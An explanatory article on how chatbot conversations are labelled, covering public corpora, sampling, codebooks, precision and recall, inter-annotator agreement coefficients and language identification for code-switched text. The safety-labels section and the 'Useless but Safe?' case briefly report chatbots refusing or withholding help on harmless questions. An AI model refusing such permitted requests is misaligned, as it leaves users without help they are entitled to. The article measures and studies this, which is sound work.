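# Labelling chatbot conversations: mixed languages, blurred categories and annotator disagreement

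## What labelling a chatbot conversation involves

Labelling a chatbot conversation means assigning categories to it, such as "concerns health", "user wanted information" or "reply was helpful". Nobody can read millions of conversations, so companies and researchers label them in bulk and then count the labels. Much of what the public knows about chatbot use comes from such counts. For example, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) counted labels that a language model had assigned, and reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, information seeking and writing account for nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations.

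An annotator is a person who assigns labels. An LLM classifier is a large language model (LLM) that sorts conversations into categories, and an LLM judge is one that rates or compares a chatbot's replies in place of a person. The same difficulties affect all three. Users mix languages (code-switching), sometimes within one sentence. Categories such as "advice" and "information" overlap. Careful annotators with the same instructions still choose different labels.

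In an invented example, a user in Delhi sends a chatbot three messages and gets a reply to each. The first is "Do din se bukhar hai aur throat mein bahut dard hai" ("I've had a fever for two days and my throat hurts a lot"). It is in romanised Hindi, which is Hindi typed in Latin letters, with the English word "throat" in the middle. The second is "Doctor ne azithromycin di hai, what does it actually do?" (the doctor has prescribed azithromycin, an antibiotic). The third is "ok thanks, ab thoda relief hai" ("ok thanks, there's some relief now"). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) describe the same pattern in real use in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a separate study with the same main title, where a user lists symptoms and then asks what a newly prescribed medicine does.

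### What the labels record

Descriptive labels record what happened in a conversation. For the fever conversation, they would be a topic (health), an intent (the user wants to know something) and a language (Hindi and English mixed). These labels are used to produce usage statistics, which people then use in arguments about jobs, schooling and regulation.

Evaluative labels record how well the chatbot did, such as whether the reply helped, whether the user completed the task, or which of two replies a reader prefers. Developers use them to compare models and to train new ones. They tend to be less reliable than descriptive labels. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, had two annotators judge whether the user's main task was complete by the end of a conversation, and the two agreed on only 62% of the sample. Many of the conversations that the study's LLM classifier marked as incomplete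 contained no task, because the user had typed only something like "Hi".

Safety labels record whether a message or a reply is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused to answer. Developers need them to find misuse, and to find chatbots that refuse harmless questions, such as one about an antibiotic. The choice of labelling tool can change whether users or chatbots appear more toxic. In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran two automatic toxicity detectors over conversations that people had shared publicly. Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user messages and 1.6% of chatbot replies, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages and 3.2% of replies.

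### Where the conversations come from

Every labelling project starts with a log of conversations. The companies that run chatbots hold the largest logs and do not release them, so outside researchers mostly work with a few public corpora.

WildChat came from GPT-based chatbots on the website Hugging Face, whose users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access. According to a comparison by Yan and colleagues, it has 3.2 million conversations from about 1.8 million users in 76 languages. LMSYS-Chat-1M has one million conversations from some 210,000 users, who were trying out 25 models on a demonstration site and on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. Yan and colleagues built their own corpus, ShareChat, from 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude that users had posted links to. Data donation is a newer method, in which users export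 their whole chat history and hand it over. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gathered 202,590 ChatGPT conversations this way from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. All were recruited on a site for paid online micro-work, and two thirds were men.

None of these groups is a fair sample of chatbot users. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat leans heavily towards proficient, frequent users. Its later months also contain many prompts built on identical templates, which look more like the output of programs than like people chatting. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat's users are anonymous, so their demographics are unclear. ShareChat is skewed differently because people choose what to post, and most of them probably don't choose a worried question about a fever. The user in Delhi is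 most likely to appear among the donated histories.

Corpora differ in more than their subject matter. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven corpora a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. For three pairs of corpora, they then selected subsets with the same mix of topics, tasks and conversation lengths, and accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points. A percentage from one corpus is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the two are similar on these measures.

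### Sampling, filtering and the choice of unit

The analyst draws a sample from the log, and the sampling method affects the result. Suppose a log holds two conversations, the fever conversation with three user messages and a programming session with 27. Health gets half the weight if the analyst draws conversations and then one message from each, but only a tenth if the analyst draws messages directly. OpenAI has used both methods. Chatterji and colleagues picked one random message from each sampled conversation. For Signals, its regularly updated usage statistics, OpenAI switched to drawing messages uniformly, and its *Download data and methodology* says that some reported shares differ as a result.

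A few heavy users can also change which task appears most common. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) reports that requests for explanations were the most common task in a WildChat sample with at most one conversation per IP address and no near-duplicate prompts. In a sample without those two limits, story writing came first because a small number of users requested many stories.

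Filters remove more conversations. The Signals sample left out deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and users who had opted out of model training or gave their age as under 18. Each exclusion has a good reason, but if a user deletes the fever conversation out of embarrassment, it is missing from the statistics, and people probably delete health questions more often than recipes. Mireshghallah and colleagues dropped conversations with fewer than 20 characters of user text and all those not marked as English. The language filter could keep or drop the fever conversation, depending on how a language detector classifies romanised Hindi.

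Someone then has to decide whether a label attaches to a single message, a turn (usually a user's message together with the reply) or the whole conversation. OpenAI labels single messages and sorts them into 24 fine topics, which are grouped into seven broad ones. Under its definitions, the first message, about the fever, is a health matter, which belongs to the broad topic Practical Guidance. The question about azithromycin could also belong there, or it could count as a request for a specific fact, which belongs to Seeking Information. The thanks at the end looks most like chitchat, which belongs to Self-Expression, so three messages about one sore throat may fall under three different broad topics.

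Labels for whole conversations avoid this scatter but hide whatever is in the minority. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella assigned one topic per conversation, so the fever conversation would count once, under Practical Guidance. For intent, they labelled every user message and took the majority. If the description of symptoms and the thanks both count as "expressing", a label for messages in which the user shares something without asking for anything, then the conversation is labelled "expressing" by two messages to one, and its only question isn't counted. Both units are valid, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell which was used.

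### The codebook and the annotator

A codebook is the set of written definitions, exclusions and examples that annotators follow. OpenAI's published codebook for Signals is written as instructions to an LLM classifier, with about five sample messages for most topics. It also has rules for awkward cases, such as choosing the purpose most relevant to the last message when a conversation shows several. This rule produces a single label, but makes that label depend on the order of the messages.

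Even with a good codebook, conversations are harder to label than single sentences, partly because their purposes change along the way. The fever conversation goes from complaint to question to thanks in three messages, and an annotator who has just written "health question" is apt to write it again. In *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them*, Chen and Yu (2022) catalogued this kind of error in ten older dialogue datasets with the help of five expert annotators. Some labels were carried over from the previous turn after they had stopped applying, some were missing, and others covered only part of what a speaker had said. Such errors, which occur because a particular example is confusing, appeared in nearly 10% of cases, compared with 5% for mix-ups between two categories. The datasets predate today's chatbots, and most of their conversations are tidier than real ones, so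 the rates may not carry over, though the kinds of error surely do.

Annotators also have to read earlier messages for context. "Ok thanks" means nothing alone, and the conversation may run to many pages. LLM classifiers get a trimmed version. OpenAI supplied up to ten earlier messages and cut each message off at 5,000 characters. To limit cost, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella assigned topics from the first five exchanges only. If the user in Delhi moves on to a cover letter in the ninth exchange, the topic label will still be based on the earlier discussion of the fever.

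The annotator also cannot ask the user anything. "Do din se bukhar hai" does not name the patient, who could be the user or the user's child. The relief in the last message could mean that the throat feels better or that the user is less worried. The user might even be a pharmacy trainee working through a practice case, which would make the conversation coursework. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) describes a partial remedy: one LLM step summarised everything a user had asked, and the next used that summary to help label a single conversation. A trainee's other questions would probably show that the case was coursework. But the method needs a user's full history, and in WildChat, researchers can only guess from IP addresses which conversations come from the same user.

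Some labels also need expertise. Anyone who reads both languages can see that the topic is health, but judging the reply takes medical knowledge. A reply saying that azithromycin will kill the germs behind the sore throat would look helpful to most readers, but a doctor would want it to mention that most sore throats are viral and that antibiotics do nothing for those. A thorough evaluation therefore needs a clinician fluent in romanised Hindi, and such annotators are scarcer and more expensive than crowdworkers.

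### Gold labels, precision and recall

Researchers test a classifier by comparing its labels with gold labels. A gold label is the single label that they agree to treat as correct for an item. It may be a majority vote, a median or one expert's decision. Yan and colleagues had two authors label 100 English messages separately and then settle their differences. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella relied on one author, who labelled 194 conversations without knowing the classifier's output and read the Urdu and Portuguese ones in translation. Neither procedure guarantees that the labels are correct, and researchers can calculate an agreement coefficient only if at least two people label the same items.

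The comparison itself is simple arithmetic. Here is an invented check of 1,000 conversations for the label "health".

| | Gold label: health | Gold label: not health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier: health** | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| **Classifier: not health** | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all conversations that belong to the category, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of conversations given the label that actually belong to the category, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of conversations in the category that were given the label, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The classifier would label 12% of conversations as concerning health, which is too high because it wrongly labels 40 conversations and misses only 20. In general, the share given the label equals prevalence times recall divided by precision (0.10 × 0.80 / 0.67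 ≈ 0.12).

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when a category is rare. The classifier in the table gets 940 of 1,000 right, or 94%, but one that never used the health label would get 90%.

Real classifiers can be much further off. For the "expressing" label, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella measured a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.35. Dividing recall by precision shows that the classifier used the label about 2.2 times as often as the annotator did, so they treat their figures for expressive use as upper bounds. Other checks measure only precision. Mireshghallah and colleagues read 20 conversations for each task that GPT-4 had assigned, found that 89% of the labels were right on average, and then discarded three tasks that scored below 70%. This check covers only the top row of the table, so it doesn't show how many conversations GPT-4 had missed.

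OpenAI's researchers do not read users' messages, so they compared the classifier's labels with human ones on WildChat and then applied the classifier to ChatGPT. Precision measured on WildChat's power users may not hold for ChatGPT's much broader public, because it depends on how common a category is as well as on the classifier. The rarer health questions are, the larger the share of false alarms among the conversations labelled "health".

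### From labels to a percentage

The last step is to add up the labels. For Signals, OpenAI classifies 100,000 messages a month, weights them so that each day counts in proportion to its traffic, and adds a little random noise to the totals so that nobody can trace them back to a single message. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) contains results up to September 2026. They cover only individual accounts, excluding business accounts and the coding tool Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use, as the company notes.

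Headline figures can easily obscure whether messages or whole conversations were labelled. Chatterji and colleagues write in their abstract that the three leading topics make up nearly 80% "of all conversations", although they classified only one randomly chosen message from each. Had the fever conversation been in their sample, it could have counted as practical guidance if the first message was drawn, or as self-expression if the last was.

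## How agreement between annotators is measured

To measure reliability, or how consistently the same items receive the same labels, researchers ask two or more annotators to label the same sample independently and then compare the labels. A usage percentage means little if a second annotator would have arrived at a very different one from the same conversations.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

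Percentage agreement is the share of items that two annotators labelled identically. It is easy to understand, but some matches happen by chance, and how many depends on the labelling scheme. Two people who label at random, using every category equally often, agree on average on half the items if there are two categories and on a third if there are three. Chance agreement is higher when one category is much more common than the others. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, discuss a set of utterances of which 95% are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two annotators who picked labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of the utterances, so real annotators who agreed on 90% would have done slightly worse than chance.

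Chance-corrected agreement takes this luck into account. The best-known version is Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for two annotators who each give every item one label:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two annotators would agree if each labelled at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond that level, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond it. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

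In an invented example, annotators A and B decide whether each conversation in two sets of 100 concerns health, and they agree on 92 conversations in each set.

| | Health is rare | Health is half the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "health" | 2 | 46 |
| Both say "not health" | 90 | 46 |
| Only A says "health" | 4 | 4 |
| Only B says "health" | 4 | 4 |
| **Observed agreement** | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| **Expected agreement** | 0.887 | 0.50 |
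| **Kappa** | 0.29 | 0.84 |

When health is rare, each annotator uses the label six times in 100, so expected agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. When health makes up half the sample, each annotator uses each label 50 times, so expected agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84.

The eight disagreements lower kappa more when the label is rare. With the rare label, random labelling would already produce 89 matches, so the annotators could improve on chance by only about 11 matches, and they miss eight of those. With the balanced label, they miss eight out of 50. Artstein and Poesio show that when a label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's "health" conversations that the other annotator also called "health". Here that share is two out of six.

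Many statisticians call this the kappa paradox, because kappa can be low even when percentage agreement is high. Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified, since reliability requires being able to tell categories apart. They have a good point, because someone who typed "not health" 100 times without reading anything would have matched annotator A on 94 conversations, two more than annotator B did.

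*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) contains examples of both situations. The study used an LLM to find and summarise Reddit posts about harms from AI. Two researchers checked whether the LLM had sorted 100 posts correctly, including 50 that it had marked as describing a harm. They agreed on 90%, with a kappa of 0.78. They also checked whether 100 of the LLM's summaries were faithful to the posts. They agreed on 92% of the summaries, but kappa was only 0.29 because nearly all of them were faithful. The published figures fit a table in which both researchers accepted 90 summaries, both rejected two, and they disagreed on eight, which is nearly the same as the invented example of the rare label.

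Researchers can also raise kappa through their choice of items. The kappa of 0.78 came from a balanced sample of posts, but the LLM marked only about one post in ten in the full collection, so a random sample would probably have given a lower kappa.

### More annotators and missing labels

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends the idea to three or more annotators by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. If two annotators call a conversation "health" and a third does not, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the conversation scores one third. Suppose three annotators label 100 conversations. All three say "not health" for 88 and "health" for four. They split over the other eight, with two of the three choosing "health" for four and only one choosing it for the other four. Observed agreement is (92 + 8 × ⅓) / 100, or 0.947. The label "health" makes up 24 of the 300 decisions, or 8%,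 so expected agreement is 0.08² + 0.92² = 0.853, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.64. The method suits projects in which every item gets the same number of labels.

Fleiss' kappa, unlike Cohen's, estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, as an older coefficient called Scott's pi does for two people. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooling when the aim is to learn how well a codebook would work for other annotators, because Cohen's kappa partly discounts disagreement that arises when one annotator uses a label more often than another. The choice rarely changes the result much. In their example of 100 utterances, Scott's pi is 0.341 and Cohen's kappa is 0.348.

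Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For plain categories, Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. In the example with three annotators, alpha is 0.639 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.638, and the difference comes from alpha's correction for sample size. With two annotators, alpha is nearly equivalent to Scott's pi, as Artstein and Poesio show. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, calls it equivalent to Cohen's kappa, which is not strictly correct.

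Alpha has two practical advantages. It can be calculated even when some labels are missing, which makes it the natural choice when, for example, only some annotators can read the Urdu conversations and only others the Portuguese ones. Researchers can also decide how serious each kind of disagreement is by assigning a distance to every pair of labels.

### Ordered scales and sets of labels

The size of a disagreement matters most for ratings. If one annotator calls a reply "very helpful" and another calls it "fairly helpful", they disagree less than if the second had called it "useless", yet Cohen's kappa counts both cases as complete disagreements. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives partial credit when the ratings are close. It is meant for two annotators and an ordered scale, while Krippendorff's alpha with an ordinal distance also gives partial credit and works for larger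 groups.

A medical example shows how much the weights matter. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reprinted the diagnoses that two neurologists had made from the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg. The scale had four steps, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same step for only 43% of the patients, which gives an unweighted kappa of 0.21. Their diagnoses were 0.74 steps apart on average, compared with the 1.19 steps expected if they had labelled at random at their usual frequencies. If the penalty for disagreement grows in proportion to the distance, the weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.74 / 1.19, or 0.38. If it grows with the square of the distance, another common choice, the result is 0.52. All three figures are correct, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the researchers state the weights.

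Conversations often deserve several labels at once, and then annotators produce sets. Suppose that one annotator labels the question about azithromycin {health} and another labels it {health, specific information}. There are two main ways to compare the sets:

- Jaccard distance is 1 minus the number of shared labels divided by the number of labels that either annotator used. Here it is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. A related measure called MASI also takes account of whether one set contains the other.
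- Hamming distance is the share of all available labels on which the annotators differ. With OpenAI's 24 topics, they differ on one, so the distance is 1/24, or 0.04.

Hamming distance counts it as agreement when both annotators leave out a topic. If one annotator had chosen only {health} and the other only {specific information}, they would still have agreed on 22 of the 24 topics. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, compare this to people who argue over whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck while agreeing that it shows no other animal. They recommend Hamming distance when the absence of a label is informative, as on an aircraft inspection checklist, and Jaccard or MASI when researchers are interested in the labels that annotators chose. Most conversation topics seem closer to the second case. Researchers can use these distances in alpha to correct for chance agreement.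 They should also look at each category separately, because an overall figure can hide a category on which the annotators hardly agree. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, which extends Fleiss' kappa to items with more than one category, recommends this check.

Alpha can vary greatly with the choice of distance. In one experiment, Artstein and Poesio asked annotators to mark the stretch of a dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. Alpha was between 0.45 and 0.55 when they compared the marked stretches as sets of words. It rose to 0.998 when they compared where each stretch began within the whole dialogue, because all the annotators had marked something close to the referring word. When they measured positions from that word instead, alpha fell as low as 0.122.

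### A case of very low agreement

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested whether chatbots become more helpful once a user with an innocent purpose explains that purpose. An LLM wrote the users' messages, so the researchers recruited 38 annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to judge whether the messages sounded natural. Three annotators rated each message on a four-point scale from "completely natural" to "not at all natural". The researchers then merged the two most natural ratings into "natural" and the other two into "unnatural".

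The majority label was "natural" for 82.1% of the 421 messages, and all three of a message's annotators chose "unnatural" for only 2.6%. Yet Cohen's kappa was 0.057 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.069, both barely above chance. The strictest annotator called 11.9% of messages natural, and the most lenient called all of them natural.

The kappa paradox does not explain this. If every annotator had ignored the messages and chosen "natural" at random 73% of the time, expected agreement would be only 61%, which leaves plenty of room for annotators to agree more often than chance. Random labelling at that rate would also have produced a majority for "natural" on 82% of messages and a unanimous "unnatural" on 2%. The study's two headline figures are close to these random results.

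Zheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to grading, arguing that annotators saw much the same thing but applied different thresholds for naturalness. They report that only 14.2% of the disagreements were between "completely natural" and "not at all natural", and they cite earlier work in which even trained annotators agreed poorly about naturalness. The wide variation in how many messages annotators accepted as natural also fits this explanation, because someone who accepts every message and someone who accepts one in eight could still rank the messages in the same order.

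The scale may instead have measured very little. Annotators who answered haphazardly but seldom chose the lowest point would also produce few extreme disagreements. Disagreement between "completely" and "mostly" natural cannot have lowered kappa, because merging the two labels had already removed it. A rank correlation between annotators, which ignores how lenient each of them is, would help to settle the matter. So would a weighted coefficient on the original four points, but the published coefficients are for the merged labels. The messages may also have barely differed. One LLM wrote them all to similar instructions, and if they were equally natural, no scale could have separated them.

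The sceptical reading looks stronger for individual messages, because one annotator's label of "natural" is almost no help in predicting the next annotator's label. The average across annotators is more reliable. Their shares of "natural" labels had a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points, so with 38 annotators the average is uncertain by only about three points, and a similar group would probably have a similar average. It is unclear whether that average is high, because the sample contained no messages by real users, and the share of those that the same annotators would have called natural is unknown.

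### Verbal bands and small samples

Papers often translate kappa into words such as "moderate" or "substantial". The words come from Landis and Koch, who proposed these bands:

| Name of the band | Values of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | above 0.8 |
| Substantial | above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| Moderate | above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| Fair | above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| Slight | from 0 up to 0.2 |
| Poor | negative |

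Landis and Koch introduced the names to discuss one example consistently, the multiple sclerosis diagnoses of patients from Winnipeg and another 69 from New Orleans. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and did not base them on data about what happens when researchers rely on labels of a given quality. On the Winnipeg table, different weights give kappa values of 0.21 and 0.38, which are both "fair", and 0.52, which is "moderate". Agreement between the invented annotators, with the same eight disagreements, is "fair" when the health category is rare and "almost perfect" when it is not.

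Content analysts, who also draw conclusions from labelled texts, follow Klaus Krippendorff's rule that values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. A kappa of 0.65 is inadequate by this rule, although another convention calls it "substantial". Krippendorff later described 0.8 as a low standard. Artstein and Poesio found in their own projects that only values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality, but they doubt that one threshold can suit every purpose. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching page from the University of York, also makes the acceptable value depend on the purpose. Labels that are too unreliable for deciding whose account to close can be good enough for a classifier that suggests help pages.

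A confidence interval for kappa is more useful than an adjective such as "substantial", particularly when annotators have labelled only a few dozen items twice. The usual way to calculate the interval is the bootstrap. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled items, putting each one back after drawing it, so some items can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates kappa for the new sample, repeats the procedure thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

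For the invented sample in which health makes up half the conversations, the interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.94. For the sample in which health is rare, it runs from slightly below zero to a little over 0.6. It is this wide because the estimate depends heavily on the two conversations that both annotators labelled "health", and about one resample in eight contains neither. With health this rare, 100 conversations are far too few to support a claim of "fair agreement".

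A bootstrap interval for kappa can mislead when one annotator gives every item the same label. Rowe and colleagues had two researchers check 14 of the LLM's labels for who was affected by a harm. One researcher accepted all 14 and the other rejected two, so they agreed on 12, or 85.7%. Expected agreement was also 12/14, which made kappa exactly zero. Every resample would give zero again, or no value if it omitted both rejected labels. The interval would have no width, which would look like perfect precision. An interval for the percentage agreement, which runs from about 64% to 100%, represents the uncertainty better in this case.

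Resampling must also match the study's design, as Menzner and Leidner point out. Zheng and colleagues' 421 messages came from 125 conversations, and the same three people rated every message in a given conversation. A bootstrap should therefore draw whole conversations, because drawing individual messages would treat them as independent and probably make the interval too narrow. Even then, resampling items labelled by two annotators cannot show how a third would have labelled them.

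### Measures that resist prevalence

Some researchers respond to the kappa paradox by changing the formula. The most common alternative is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2001. It has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement. For two categories, where *p* is the pooled share of one of them, the two baselines are:

- Fleiss' kappa and Scott's pi: *p*² + (1 − *p*)²
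- AC1: 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The baselines always add up to 1, and both are 0.5 when the categories are balanced. As one category becomes rare, kappa's baseline rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0. For the invented rare label, AC1's baseline is 0.113 and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or 0.91. For the balanced label, AC1 is 0.84, the same as kappa.

The case for AC1 is that kappa can be useless when annotators agree most. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 when one of two outcomes makes up more than about 60% of cases. In one constructed table from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, kappa is negative despite high agreement, while AC1 stays close to the percentage agreement. Rowe and colleagues make the same argument and report an AC1 of 0.84 for the 14 labels with a kappa of zero. Zero does seem an absurd score for two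 people who agreed on 12 items out of 14. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

The main objection to AC1 is that it can be high when annotators are guessing. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who ignored the items and assigned each label at random 20% of the time. Fleiss-type kappa averaged about zero, as it should for guesses, but AC1 averaged 0.53. The effect is larger with a rarer label. Two annotators who said "health" at random 6% of the time would reach an AC1 of 0.87, close to the 0.91 in the invented example. AC1 also depends on categories that nobody used. In a small worked example with 31 possible labels, Menzner and Leidner found an AC1 of 0.90, which dropped to 0.65 when they removed the 20 labels that no annotator had chosen. The kappa-type coefficient was 0.23 both times.

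The verbal labels for ranges of kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", can also mislead when they are applied to other coefficients. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which the usual table labels "moderate" and "substantial" respectively. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying these labels to AC1 at all, because its values are not comparable with kappa's. A researcher who switches coefficients after seeing a low kappa, and keeps the labels, makes the agreement sound better without any change in the annotations.

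The right measure depends on what the labels are for. Rowe and colleagues wanted to know whether their summaries were mostly faithful, and both researchers accepted about 90 out of 100, which is good evidence that they were, whatever the kappa. If the goal had been to find and remove the unfaithful summaries, the low kappa would have mattered, because the two researchers agreed on hardly any of those. Usage statistics about rare topics are closer to this second purpose. The safest practice is to publish the full table, or at least separate agreement figures for "yes" and "no". For the invented rare label these are 33% and 96%, and a reader learns more from them than from either coefficient.

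### What no coefficient can show

All these measures use only the labels, so they count a mistake and a difference of judgement the same way. If one annotator calls "ok thanks, ab thoda relief hai" a health message and another calls it chitchat, that is one disagreement, whether they judged the message differently or one of them misread "relief" or clicked the wrong button. Someone has to go back to the conversation, and preferably ask the annotators, to find out which it was.

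Agreement coefficients also don't measure whether labels are correct. Two annotators without medical training may both mark the reply about azithromycin killing germs as helpful, and this shared mistake will raise their kappa.

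## Deciding what language a conversation is in

Most projects assign the language label first, because it determines which annotators can read a conversation and often whether the conversation stays in the sample. Careful annotators can disagree about this label. The three messages from the user in Delhi contain Hindi words, English words and the name of a drug, all in Latin letters, and annotators could call the conversation Hindi, English or mixed without misreading any of it.

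### What counts as code-switching

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages within one conversation, message or sentence. The linguist John Gumperz, quoted in *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026), described it as setting passages from two grammatical systems side by side in one exchange. *Simple yet Effective Code-Switching Language Identification with Multitask Pre-Training and Transfer Learning* (2023) distinguishes switches between sentences, within a sentence and within a word. A tweet quoted in *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2024) switches between sentences: "delete that tweet. . . ya lo hize" (Spanish for "I already did it"). The first fever message switches within a sentence, at "throat". French speakers switch within a word when they say "il a switché" ("he switched"), which puts a French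 ending on an English verb.

Borrowing is the hardest thing to distinguish from code-switching. Hindi speakers who know no English say "doctor", so the word is arguably Hindi, while "throat" still has an everyday Hindi equivalent, so using it is probably a switch. Many words lie between the two. Burchell and colleagues give the example "hoy me siento bien senior" ("today I feel really senior"), and point out that every loanword began as a switch and that even expert annotators disagree about such cases. *Challenges of Computational Processing of Code-Switching* (2016) discusses a Turkish-German corpus whose annotators disagreed over whether "leggings" was English or German. It also reports a project in which almost 7% of the distinct words were labelled with more than one language, though some of those words may exist in both.

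Romanised text need not involve any switching between languages. "Do din se bukhar hai" is plain Hindi in Latin letters. It could also be Urdu, because the two languages share most of their everyday grammar and vocabulary and differ most visibly in script.

Dialects raise a similar problem. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had more than 80 volunteers label web text in 109 language varieties. Labels conflicted on only 3.2% of the lines that several people had labelled, but more than half of those conflicts were between two kinds of Arabic, such as Modern Standard and Egyptian. The 3.2% probably understates the difficulty of the task, since volunteers chose a language first and then received documents that software had already sorted into it. Molina, Rey-Villamizar and colleagues (2019) found in *Overview for the Second Shared Task on Language Identification in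 Code-Switched Data* that the competing automatic systems also did worse at separating Standard from dialectal Arabic than at separating Spanish from English.

A creole is a language in its own right that grew out of contact between others, so a person speaking one isn't switching between languages. Many linguists class Singlish, the everyday English-based speech of Singapore, as a creole. "The clinic close already, then how?" uses only English words with Singlish grammar, and means "The clinic has closed, so what do we do now?" An annotator from Singapore would recognise it as Singlish, while one from Ohio would probably label it as English with mistakes.

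Some conversations contain a second language that the user isn't using to address the chatbot. A tenant pastes a 300-word letter in French from a landlord and adds "what does he want?", which makes the message 99% French by word count. Another user types "Translate into English: mujhe bukhar hai" ("I have a fever"), where the Hindi is only the text to be translated. Such requests can be common. In the four-country ChatGPT data, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that Urdu–English translation was the largest cluster of conversations in Pakistan, at 7.2%.

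A Brazilian programmer who pastes forty lines of Python and asks "por que não funciona?" ("why doesn't it work?") has written only Portuguese, although the keywords in the code are English. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) counted switches between Chinese and English in the reasoning of language models, and treated code and formulas as belonging to no language. It removed the formulas and then told the two languages apart by their characters. This method works for Chinese and English but would not separate romanised Hindi from English, because both use the same letters.

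"The language of this conversation" could therefore mean the language of most of the words, the language the user wrote in, or the language the user wants back. For the tenant with the French letter, the first is French and the other two are English. Burchell and colleagues advise researchers to choose a definition that suits the purpose of the labels. An annotator who has to read the landlord's letter needs to know that it is in French, but a count of French-speaking users should not include this tenant.

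### How a detector identifies a language

For large logs, researchers use automatic language identification. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, describe the design behind several leading detectors, including GlotLID, which covers some 2,000 languages:

1. The program splits the text into words at the spaces, and each word into overlapping strings of up to six characters. "Bukhar" yields "buk", "ukh", "khar" and so on.
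2. Each string has a list of numbers, or vector, that the program learned from texts in known languages. Adding up the vectors of its strings gives a vector for the word, and averaging over the words gives one for the whole text.
3. The program compares this average with a vector for each language, which produces a score per language.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities: P(language) = exp(score) / sum of exp(score) over all languages.
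5. It reports the language with the highest probability.

In the fourth step, raising one language's probability lowers the others, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If a message scores 3 for Hindi, 2 for English and far below zero for every other language, the probabilities are about 0.73 for Hindi, 0.27 for English and close to zero for the rest. An analyst might read the 0.27 as "probably not English", although the message may contain several clearly English words. The formula is meant to identify a single language, so it has no correct result for a mixed message.

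Detectors also fail on short texts because they have little to average. Radoła and colleagues found that GlotLID gave the correct language a mean probability of 0.98 for whole sentences but only 0.31 for single words. It labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. Informal spelling also causes errors because detectors depend on familiar strings of letters. Burchell and colleagues tested two detectors on a Turkish-English message with drawn-out spellings, "acilsinnnnnn" and "bursaaaaa". One labelled it Latvian, and the other labelled it both Latgalian (a relative of Latvian) and Wolof, a West African language.

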